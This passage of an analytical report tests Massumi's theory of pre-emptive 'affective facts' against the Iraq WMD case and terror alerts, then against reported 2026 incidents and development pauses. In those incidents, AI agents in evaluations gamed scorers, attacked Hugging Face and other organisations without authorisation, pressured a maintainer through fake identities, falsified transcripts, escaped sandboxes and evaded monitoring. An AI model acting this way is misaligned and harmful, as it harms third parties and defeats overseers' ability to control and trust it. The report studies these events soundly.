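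Massumi also changed how long the laboratory took to identify the flour, from one day in his 2005 version to two weeks in the 2015 version. The difference affects his evidence that the press kept the alarming name, which is an article in the Montreal newspaper *La Presse* of 10 May. If the result came after one day, the journalists already knew about the flour and used the frightening name anyway, as he claims. If it took two weeks from an incident at the beginning of May, the article appeared before the result, and "toxic substance alert" was a reasonable name because nobody had yet identified the substance.

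None of this refutes the general mechanism, but it leaves Massumi's best-known example of it with very little evidence behind it.

### The weapons that no search could rule out

A laboratory could settle what the powder was, but in the 2015 version Massumi argues that no such test could settle the case for invading Iraq, because its defenders could always retreat to a weaker claim. The strongest claim was that Saddam Hussein had the weapons. When searchers did not find any, Bush said that Saddam had the capability to make them and could have passed that capability on to terrorists. Massumi replies that Saddam did not have the capability either, but that this made no difference, because defenders could still say that he would have made the weapons if he had been able to.

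Massumi calls this reasoning the double conditional, "could have" plus "would have". The "would have" claim is about Saddam's character and intentions, so inspectors can't refute it by searching warehouses. Massumi also finds the double conditional in a complaint by neoconservatives at the Pentagon that the CIA paid too much attention to what Saddam could do and too little to what he would do if he could.

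| Claim about Iraq | What could count against it | What the Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Saddam had the weapons | A search of the country | No stockpiles |
| He could make them | Inspection of factories, materials and staff | A capability essentially destroyed in 1991 |
| He would have made them if he could | Evidence about his aims, such as documents, interrogations and past conduct | A wish to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended |

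Massumi goes a little too far when he treats the third claim as beyond all evidence. People often test claims about what somebody would do, as a bank does when it judges whether an applicant would repay a loan. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, concluded that Saddam did want chemical weapons back. It relied on evidence such as his use of them against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s and what his captured officials told interrogators.

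So the third claim may well have been true, but it could not justify the invasion. Changing "has" to "would if he could" preserved the accusation but removed the part that had made war seem urgent. If a ruler wants weapons he cannot make, the obvious response is to keep him from acquiring the means, which sanctions and inspections appear to have done for twelve years. The same claim also fits any hostile government with ambitions beyond its means.

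A failed search can even make a threat look larger. David Kay, who first led the Survey Group, told the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong" about the weapons. He added that Iraq had perhaps been more dangerous than anyone thought before the war, because order was breaking down and people with knowledge of weapons might have sold what they knew. He may have inferred this soundly from what his team learned, but Massumi's theory also predicts his conclusion. An outsider who knew only that officials still saw a threat could not tell whether they were reasoning from evidence or in the way Massumi describes.

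In Massumi's other example, the feared thing did arrive. Before the Iraq war, the Bush administration claimed that Saddam had ties to al-Qaeda, and it later had to withdraw the claim. In a radio address in June 2005, Bush said that whatever people thought of his decision to remove Saddam, terrorists had since made Iraq a central front in their war. Massumi takes Bush to be arguing that the presence of terrorists after the invasion showed they would have been there before if they could. He points out that the invasion itself had brought them. This makes Iraq a much better example than the flour alert of pre-emption causing what it was meant to prevent.

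### Alarms at home

According to Massumi, a threat of this kind can never be over, because an attack that hasn't come could still come later, and one that has come leaves the possibility of a worse one. He thinks the attacks of September 2001 made this open-ended fear a permanent background condition, and that pre-emption then spread from war to domestic government.

The US government introduced a colour-coded terror alert in March 2002. In *Fear (The spectrum said)*, Massumi describes how the level moved between yellow and orange and never came down to the blue and green of relative calm. The alerts seldom gave the source, nature or place of the danger, and he calls them "signals without signification". He thinks they were meant to raise and lower the public's anxiety without letting people panic or get used to it. The government could count on the population to react but could not control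 what each person did.

A very specific alarm can also be unfounded. In October 2005 New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, announced a threat to bomb the city's transport system in nineteen places at once, and said the city had never received one so precise. Police searched passengers and destroyed a suspicious bottle at Penn Station. The next day the Department of Homeland Security said it doubted the threat was credible, while the police commissioner defended the response by citing how detailed the information had been. Massumi concludes that officials judge an alarm by how quickly and fittingly people respond to it, and hardly at all by whether it was true. He adds that nobody in the press asked what had happened to the people arrested in Iraq over the supposed plot.

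Massumi also reports that US authorities evacuated airports 118 times in 2003 and 276 times in 2004, and that none of these evacuations involved an actual attempted attack. We can't conclude from these 394 false alarms alone that the evacuations were unreasonable, because that also depends on how likely an attack seemed each time and how many people it would have killed.

Massumi's harshest domestic example is the detention of people at Guantánamo Bay. In August 2007 Bush explained that he could not simply close the prison because no country would take the detainees the government wanted to send home, and because many of the people held there were, he said, killers. Massumi argues that the government had too little evidence to try some of these men even before its own military commissions, yet the fear attached to them was enough to keep them locked up.

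Massumi calls this way of governing ontopower, a power that works by bringing things into being. A summary of his book *Ontopower* says that threats are now "felt into reality" whether or not there is credible intelligence.

In "Preemption Today" Massumi notes that NATO strategy now mentions pre-emption explicitly, and he says its logic also operates in machine-learning systems. An invented example shows how software could fit his description. Two districts each have 100 offences a year. Police record 10 per cent of offences under normal patrols and 20 per cent under heavier patrols. In the first year they happen to record 11 in one district and 9 in the other. A program trained on these records sends extra patrols to the first district. The next year police record about 20 offences there and 10 in the other, so the program's forecast looks correct.

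This is a real loop, in which acting on a prediction produces the evidence for it. But it doesn't depend on affect, since neither the program nor its data involves fear. It is also easy to detect, because a survey of crime victims would show that the two districts had the same amount of crime.

### Did Americans go on believing in the weapons?

Opinion polls can directly test Massumi's claim that repetition made the presence of the weapons a fact for "the vast majority of Americans", before the war and for at least its first year. Large majorities did believe in the weapons before the invasion, but opinion afterwards was more complicated.

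Steven Kull, Clay Ramsay and Evan Lewis (2003), in *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, reported polls of 3,334 Americans taken between June and September 2003. Only 22 per cent thought that US forces had found weapons of mass destruction, while 48 per cent thought that investigators had found clear evidence of close links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and 25 per cent thought that world opinion had favoured the war. Support for the war was 23 per cent among people who held none of these mistaken beliefs, 53 per cent among those who held one, 78 per cent among those who held two and 86 per cent among those who held all three.

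Mistakes also varied with people's news source. Of those who relied mainly on Fox News, 80 per cent held at least one of the three beliefs, compared with 23 per cent of those who relied on public broadcasting. Viewers choose their channels, so the networks may not have caused the difference. But if the alarm had worked mainly on bodies, below the level of argument and information, it would be odd for people's mistakes to follow what they had read and heard so closely.

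*The Separate Realities of Bush and Kerry Supporters* (2004), a report from the same research programme, covers a poll from October 2004, after the Survey Group had published its findings. In the poll, 72 per cent of Bush's supporters said that Iraq had possessed either actual weapons or a major programme to develop them, compared with 26 per cent of supporters of his opponent, John Kerry. When asked whether the United States should have gone to war if its intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq was not making such weapons or supporting al-Qaeda, 58 per cent of Bush's supporters said no.

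That answer is a problem for Massumi, who argues that a felt threat justifies a war whatever the facts turn out to be. Most of Bush's supporters thought that the facts did matter, and they supported the war because they had the facts wrong. But they kept their beliefs despite a well-publicized official report to the contrary, which still needs explaining.

The beliefs could also spread. In Harris polls, the share of American adults who thought Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at the time of the invasion rose from 36 per cent in February 2005 to 50 per cent in July 2006. A month before the second poll, two Republican members of Congress had announced that troops had recovered about 500 old chemical munitions, most of them from before the 1991 Gulf War. The polls can't prove that the announcement caused the increase, but if it did, people were responding to what they took for evidence.

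Massumi says the missing weapons did not reduce public support for the war until photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib produced a feeling strong enough to compete with the fear. He dates the first majority against the war to the summer of 2005, more than a year after the photographs appeared in April 2004. Gallup found 54 per cent calling the war a mistake as early as June 2004, which fits his explanation better than his own date does. But April 2004 was also the deadliest month for American troops up to then, and the political scientist John Mueller, in *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005), attributed the decline in support to mounting casualties, as in Korea and Vietnam.

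### Corrections and terror warnings

Experiments can examine more directly why false beliefs last. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 undergraduates a mock news story in which Bush defended the war. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also reported that the Survey Group had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim that Iraq had possessed the weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before the troops arrived. The correction made very liberal students less likely to agree, but it made conservatives *more* likely to agree, a result Nyhan and Reifler called a backfire effect.

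The wording of the question helped to produce this result, which resembles an affective fact in a laboratory. The question included a reason why nobody had found anything, so a student could accept the whole correction and still agree. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with a simpler question, the effect did not appear among conservatives as a group, only among those who considered Iraq the most important problem facing the country.

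Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for backfire on a much larger scale. For *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they ran five experiments with more than 10,100 participants and tested corrections on 52 issues, many chosen because they divide Americans by party. They found no correction that reliably pushed people further from the truth. People who read a correction generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts were unwelcome to their side.

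This is strong evidence against any general claim that a felt threat makes people immune to facts, but weaker evidence against Massumi's claim about political justification. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood later together tested corrections of statements that Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made readers' beliefs more accurate, including those of his supporters, but hardly changed their opinion of him. Similarly, some voters may have accepted that there were no weapons in Iraq and stayed loyal to the president who had warned of them. But the experiment does not show that fear was responsible, since party loyalty would produce the same pattern.

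Robb Willer's *The Effects of Government-Issued Terror Warnings on Presidential Approval Ratings* (2004) is the most direct test of whether alarms have political effects. Willer identified 26 occasions between February 2001 and May 2004 when the government reported an increased threat of terrorism, and compared them with 131 Gallup polls. Bush's approval rating rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points after a warning. His rating on the economy also rose, although a terror warning contains no news about the economy. This finding fits Massumi best because it suggests that a feeling about one subject affected opinion on another.

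The rise was small, however, and seems to have been short-lived. Warnings also tended to accompany other events, such as arrests or attacks abroad, that might have raised the president's rating anyway. And Willer measured approval rather than fear, so he could not show that anyone's body had reacted before their mind did. People who believed the warnings might instead have decided that this was a bad time to criticize the president.

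### Leys's objection

The historian of science Ruth Leys thinks the problem begins with the definition of affect. In *The Turn to Affect* (2011), she argues that Massumi and others treat affect as a bodily process that occurs before, and independently of, meaning, belief and intention. They then conclude that politics works largely at that level, and that people's reasons matter much less than people think.

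Leys objects first to the scientific evidence. Massumi relies on experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who asked people to move a finger whenever they liked and to note when they became aware of wanting to. Electrical activity in the brain began roughly half a second before the movement, but awareness came only about a fifth of a second before it. Leys replies that to conclude from this that intention comes too late, one must already think of the mind as separate from the brain and body, and as having to issue an order before anything can start. A pianist does not consciously decide on each note, and nobody concludes that the performance was unintentional.

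Massumi also uses a German study in which children watched different versions of a short film about a melting snowman and rated the saddest scenes as the most pleasant. He infers a gap between what an image is about and the effect it has. But an ordinary explanation is that children, like adults, can enjoy a sad story, though only if they follow what it is about.

Leys's objection applies directly to the flour. White powder, which frightens nobody in a bakery, frightened people at an airport in 2005 because they knew that somebody had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001 and killed five people. Without that belief, there would have been no alarm. Massumi half concedes this when he writes that the name "toxic substance" gave the fear its particular quality, since a name can do so only for people who understand it.

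She also objects on political grounds. People who disagree about whether Iraq had weapons can look for evidence, and one of them will turn out to be wrong, but people who merely have different feelings have nothing to disagree about. *The Aesthetic Politics of Affect*, an essay on the collection that contains Massumi's 2010 version, gives an example of where this can lead. In August 2001 the Australian government refused to let a Norwegian freighter, the *Tampa*, bring 438 rescued Afghans into its territory. Two contributors to the collection, Lone Bertelsen and Andrew Murphie, treat the ship's red colour as far more important than the opinions and arguments about the ship, although the dispute would probably have gone the same way had it been another colour.

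The political theorist William Connolly, whom Leys had also criticized, replied to her that he does not deny intention. He thinks that intentions form gradually from bodily tendencies that already carry habit, culture and something like rudimentary thought. Adam Frank and Elizabeth Wilson objected that she had grouped very different theories together, and that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, another of her targets, never separated affect from thinking. Massumi has since said that he was surprised to be classed as an affect theorist, because he regards affect as one dimension of every event and sees no sense in studying it separately.

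These replies make the position more believable but less distinctive. If affect already contains learned meanings, then an alarm works partly because people believe what it tells them, and better information should weaken it, as the experiments on corrections suggest it often does. Three of Massumi's points remain useful and do not depend on a theory of the body: people act on alarms before anyone can check them, the action has real costs, and the official name of an incident can outlast the finding that nothing was there.

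### Telling a real threat from an empty one

Suppose that one suspicious powder in a thousand is anthrax, and that people are equally frightened whether it is anthrax or flour. The standard rule for revising a probability says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the threat is real ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not).

If fear is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the chance of anthrax stays at one in a thousand, however frightened people are. Suppose instead that a laboratory test detects 99 per cent of anthrax samples and wrongly reports anthrax in 1 per cent of harmless ones. A positive result then raises the chance to about 9 per cent, and a negative result lowers it to about one in 100,000.

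Massumi's theory is about the part of the process in which the fraction is 1. He explains how a threat can have effects without being real, but the same mechanism would operate if the threat were real, so his theory can't be used to identify which threats are empty. He only knows that the Montreal alert was false because a laboratory tested the powder, and that Iraq had no weapons because people searched for them. Anyone who wants to use his theory to dismiss a warning about anthrax, a weapons programme or an AI system first has to show by ordinary means that the threat isn't real.

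Massumi could answer that officials had to act before the laboratory had results, and that pre-emption operates in this interval. Officials at the airport did have to act that early, but this does not make their response pre-emptive in Anderson's sense. Somebody had named a specific danger, and police sealed off an area from outside until they knew more, which is precaution. Hosing people down to limit the effects of exposure is closer to preparedness. Only the disruption that Massumi describes, which the Canadian Press reporter did not see, resembles pre-emption.

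His two main cases also differ in whether officials could reverse the response. The Montreal authorities could end the alert after a negative test, but by the time searchers in Iraq had found no weapons, it was too late to call off the invasion.

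## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and whether the threat is only felt

In 2026 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own over many steps, broke into the systems of real organisations during tests run by the agents' developers. These break-ins complicate the case for treating warnings that AI could cause human extinction as what Massumi calls an affective fact. The warnings seem to fit the term well because extinction has not happened, but many people fear it and politicians have started to respond.

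The break-ins are direct evidence that AI agents sometimes do harmful things that nobody authorized, but only indirect evidence that AI may kill everyone. People who discuss the break-ins often conflate these two claims.

### The critics' case

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems. The Center for AI Safety then compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that warning to the European Parliament. In California, supporters of a 2024 safety bill wanted to protect the public from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". This aim is close to pre-emption in Anderson's sense. But the governor vetoed the bill,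 so it is better evidence of attention to the story than of a change in the law.

For their review, Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of academic research in September 2024 and found 233 records. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria left 81, each of which at least two of them read. Many of the papers treat AI as a rival to humans. A considerable share connect the loss of control with consciousness or sentience, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Numerical forecasts are common and vary widely. One paper suggests that a certain type of AI system could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent, while another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look objective. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics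 that AI development depends on.

*AI going rogue?* (2026), a short summary from Human-IST, Bareis's institute in Fribourg, reports "a complete lack of interdisciplinarity" in the sample, but the paper itself describes a few exceptions.

The review shows that much of this literature is badly argued. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and a machine does not need to be conscious to do damage. The sample also leaves out blogs, books and commentaries, where Bareis and colleagues acknowledge most of the debate takes place. They say that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are, yet they conclude that the futures are "wishful worries" that policymakers should not prioritize.

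El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, addresses the evidence more directly. He argues that an AI catastrophe requires AI systems that keep improving themselves, strategic awareness in those systems, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, where misalignment means pursuing something other than what people intended. He writes that nobody had observed any of the three as of November 2025, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023. He also notes that annual spending on research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. The MMLU figures don't prove much, because scores can't exceed 100 per cent and so have less room to improve as they rise. His argument that the three conditions had not been observed is stronger,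 but it depends on a record that ends in November 2025.

The critic closest to Massumi is the geographer Stephanie Wakefield. *Frontier Panic* (Wakefield, 2026), published on 30 July, shortly after news of the first break-in, compares fear of AI with fear of climate change. She thinks people came to treat projected climate futures as "already operative threats". She accepts that the break-in happened, but objects to the calls for tighter safeguards and shutdowns that followed, because she thinks they will stifle experimentation.

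### What the agents did

Wakefield discusses the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to, and some noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

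The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but expected an automated scorer to reject it because they had not found it in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI says it had unintentionally reinforced similar cheating during training.

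OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs. The company's technical report describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents taking the same test. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their account is independent but incomplete. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and they had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

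OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organisations in six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models took real companies for part of the exercise, at least at first. The oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself that it was not, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had pursued a goal of its own.

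The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

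| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents reached the internet | They broke through the controls | Testers left access open by mistake | Testers allowed it |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the attack | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| Result | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Models entered the systems of three organisations | Investigators found no real-world harm |

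Anthropic's figure amounts to about one run in 23,500. AISI's is far higher, especially for Mythos 5, which acted without permission in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. But Anthropic counted only actual break-ins, across many kinds of test. AISI also counted failed attempts, and its figure comes from a single hard exercise that sometimes looked impossible because of a misconfiguration. Neither figure measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

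More cases have come to light since then. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Two weeks later, after reviewing the AISI case, the company said it was very hard to steer Mythos 5 away from the attack, even by telling the model that it was dealing with real people. It added that its newer models are less likely to do this. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) counts 19 cases on OpenAI's public incident page. In the latest, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using to check results tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

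Counts of AI agent incidents vary widely. METR has documented 44 across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) covers a much broader category of events under investigation, some of which may turn out to be harmless. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 17 November, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

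### Does the claim survive when its object is missing?

Massumi's flour alert kept its frightening name after the laboratory had ruled out poison. By contrast, actual break-ins support the claim that agents act without authorization. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so the victim and the developer each had evidence of it.

People have often limited their claims where the evidence has been thin. Transluce, a research lab, reported that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website but said it could not confidently link them to OpenAI. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern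 but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

The claim about extinction will always survive this test, because nobody will be around to inspect a completed extinction. The test therefore can't distinguish a sound warning from an empty one. A more useful test is whether the claim survives when its early signs are missing. Someone who expects catastrophe can say that today's models *would* pursue goals of their own if they were more capable, much as defenders of the Iraq war said that Saddam Hussein would have built the weapons if he could.

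Researchers can, however, give a model an opportunity and repeat the experiment thousands of times, whereas nobody could give Saddam the means to build weapons and see what he did. The 2026 cases suggest that some models pursue an assigned task far beyond its limits, but they do not show a model adopting a hostile purpose. Tests of this kind also have a weakness, since AISI can't be certain when its agents understood that they were affecting the real world. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

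### Does the alarm itself produce the harm?

Massumi's account fits the break-ins surprisingly well here, because looking for the danger created an opportunity for it to occur. All three main cases happened during tests that people were running because they were worried about AI-assisted hacking. The testers had switched off safeguards to find out how dangerous the models could be, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour.

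But this does not explain why the agents behaved as they did. In May, OpenAI's agents were already trying to get around network restrictions in training runs unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the files it needed. The model that sent the tip to the Philadelphia police was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

Critics attribute a different kind of harm to the alarm about extinction. El Louadi thinks it diverts money and attention from present problems, helps the dominant companies avoid regulation, and persuades the public to accept job losses and surveillance as necessary to prevent an apocalypse. These harms would be serious, but he doesn't measure them, and they are not extinction. To cause extinction, the alarm would have to have a more drastic effect, such as frightening someone into building a dangerous system before a rival does.

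The argument about distraction also assumes that preparing for a catastrophe and dealing with present harms require different measures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI isolated its test systems more strictly, increased its monitoring and delayed some training. Someone who cared only about computer security and dismissed the risk of extinction could have asked for much the same measures.

### Could evidence lower the alarm?

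Reassuring evidence about unauthorized action is easy to describe. AISI could repeat its exercise with newer models, tell them clearly what is off limits, and count how often they obey. Anthropic finds it hopeful that its most recent model was the one that stopped, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

A drop in reported incidents would not be very reassuring, because reports can come months after the incidents. In mid-October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September. The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of them, although only on a small scale.

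It is harder to say what should reassure people about extinction. One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". She may be right, but another attack would look like further proof of the danger, and a year without one would also fit her forecast.

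Under probability theory, break-ins and their absence cannot both be reasons for more alarm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction. They also think that break-ins like those of 2026 had a 90 per cent chance of happening if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 60 per cent chance if it is not, because badly contained software that is good at hacking will cause trouble either way.

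| What happens | Chance of extinction afterwards |
|---|---|
| Agents break in | 7.3% |
| Agents do not break in | 1.3% |

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change does not depend on them. If the break-ins raise the estimate, a year without any must lower it. The increase here is small because break-ins were likely in both cases. According to the Associated Press, industry critics blame many of the incidents on poor security at the companies. The more likely poor security alone was to cause such incidents, the closer the 60 per cent moves to 90, and the less anyone can infer from them about extinction.

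El Louadi argues that after sixty years without the required phenomena, people should revise their estimates towards scepticism. The same rule applies to sceptics, so he should revise his own estimate a little in the other direction when hundreds of agents divide up work, reason about how a scorer will judge them and try to alter their own records. OpenAI notes that the agents often got in each other's way, and their behaviour probably falls short of what he means by strategic awareness, but it is closer than anything he described in 2025.

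For AI agents to go from break-ins to causing human extinction, they would still have to become much more capable, cause serious harm outside tests, and defeat everyone who tried to stop them, on a scale that left no survivors. The 2026 incidents are some evidence about how agents behave and how slowly people notice, but hardly any evidence about whether agents could kill everyone.

### What fear explains

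Bareis and colleagues point out that extinction makes a dramatic story and that AI companies benefit from the attention. Both would be true whether or not AI is dangerous, so neither is strong evidence against the danger. During the Cuban missile crisis, people were terrified and politicians used the fear, but the missiles were real. The companies' motives are a good reason to want independent investigators, but they don't fully explain the disclosures, because OpenAI's report also documents warnings that its own staff failed to act on.

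Massumi is more helpful on how the alarm spread. Like the officials in Montreal, people reacted before anyone could tell them exactly what had happened. Wakefield describes calls for a shutdown as soon as the news broke and, a few days later, an open letter signed by employees of every major AI lab. The METR investigators did not publish their findings until 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI's announcement.

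The names people gave the incidents also made them sound more alike than they were. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) covers cases at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic under one headline, although it explains that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to misconfigured tests. AISI stresses that its agents never escaped from their test environment. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never wanted. That term describes the known cases better, though his title still uses "going rogue".

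The agents' attack on Hugging Face is an odd parallel to Massumi's theory. They spent days on it because they expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers. OpenAI had never built that check into its version of the test, so the attack did nothing for their scores. The expectation of a check that did not exist led to a real break-in, and it did so without fear, unless the agents have feelings.

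## Development pauses

A development pause is a halt to some or all AI development, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Campaigners had been demanding pauses since 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training after the break-ins of 2026. Anderson did not discuss AI, but his table lists moratoriums on new technologies under precaution. The classification of AI pauses below is this report's own reading of his scheme.

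A pause aims to prevent the feared event rather than limit its effects, and it halts a process that would otherwise continue. Both features suggest precaution, but two of Anderson's other criteria take more care to apply. He expects people who take precautions to stand outside the process they halt. A government that bans a training run is outside it, but a company that delays its own model is still part of the competition that drives the process, and its rivals can carry on. He also expects a determinate threat, which means someone must have identified the danger.

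### What people have asked developers to stop

In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in all training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No pause followed, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*.

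In October 2025 the same institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a term for AI that would outperform people at practically every mental task. Its signatories want a ban on developing such AI until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. (An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, has a similar title.) He proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators.

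On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

| Proposal | What developers would stop or slow | For how long | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The passage of time, though signatories also wanted confidence that risks would be manageable |
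| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | All development of superintelligence | No fixed period | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The rate at which models become more capable | He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" | Safety work catching up |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Progress past agreed levels of capability | No fixed period | A developer showing that its safeguards are sufficient |

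All four count as precaution, because Anderson's definition covers constraining a process as well as halting it.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about research, but the 2023 letter's signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules that outsiders would audit. Amodei's current proposal is close to this.

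The threat has become more specific since 2023, when the signatories worried about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilization. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If companies slow down and no such swarm appears, nobody will know whether he was right.

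### The halts of 2026

On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* describes a narrower pause, a two-week stop to the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

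OpenAI's next halt was broader, covering training and evaluation of its most capable models. It came after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October.

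Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents used previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It says it found no easy way agents could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them.

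There is some reason to doubt how good those monitors were. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

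Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. This latest delay did not follow an incident. Anthropic is using the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to such work. It says it has already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. Smaller research projects continue, but Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some advanced models, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

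At the beginning of December 2026, then, OpenAI was training its frontier models again and Anthropic's delay was still running.

### Containing one escape and preventing the next

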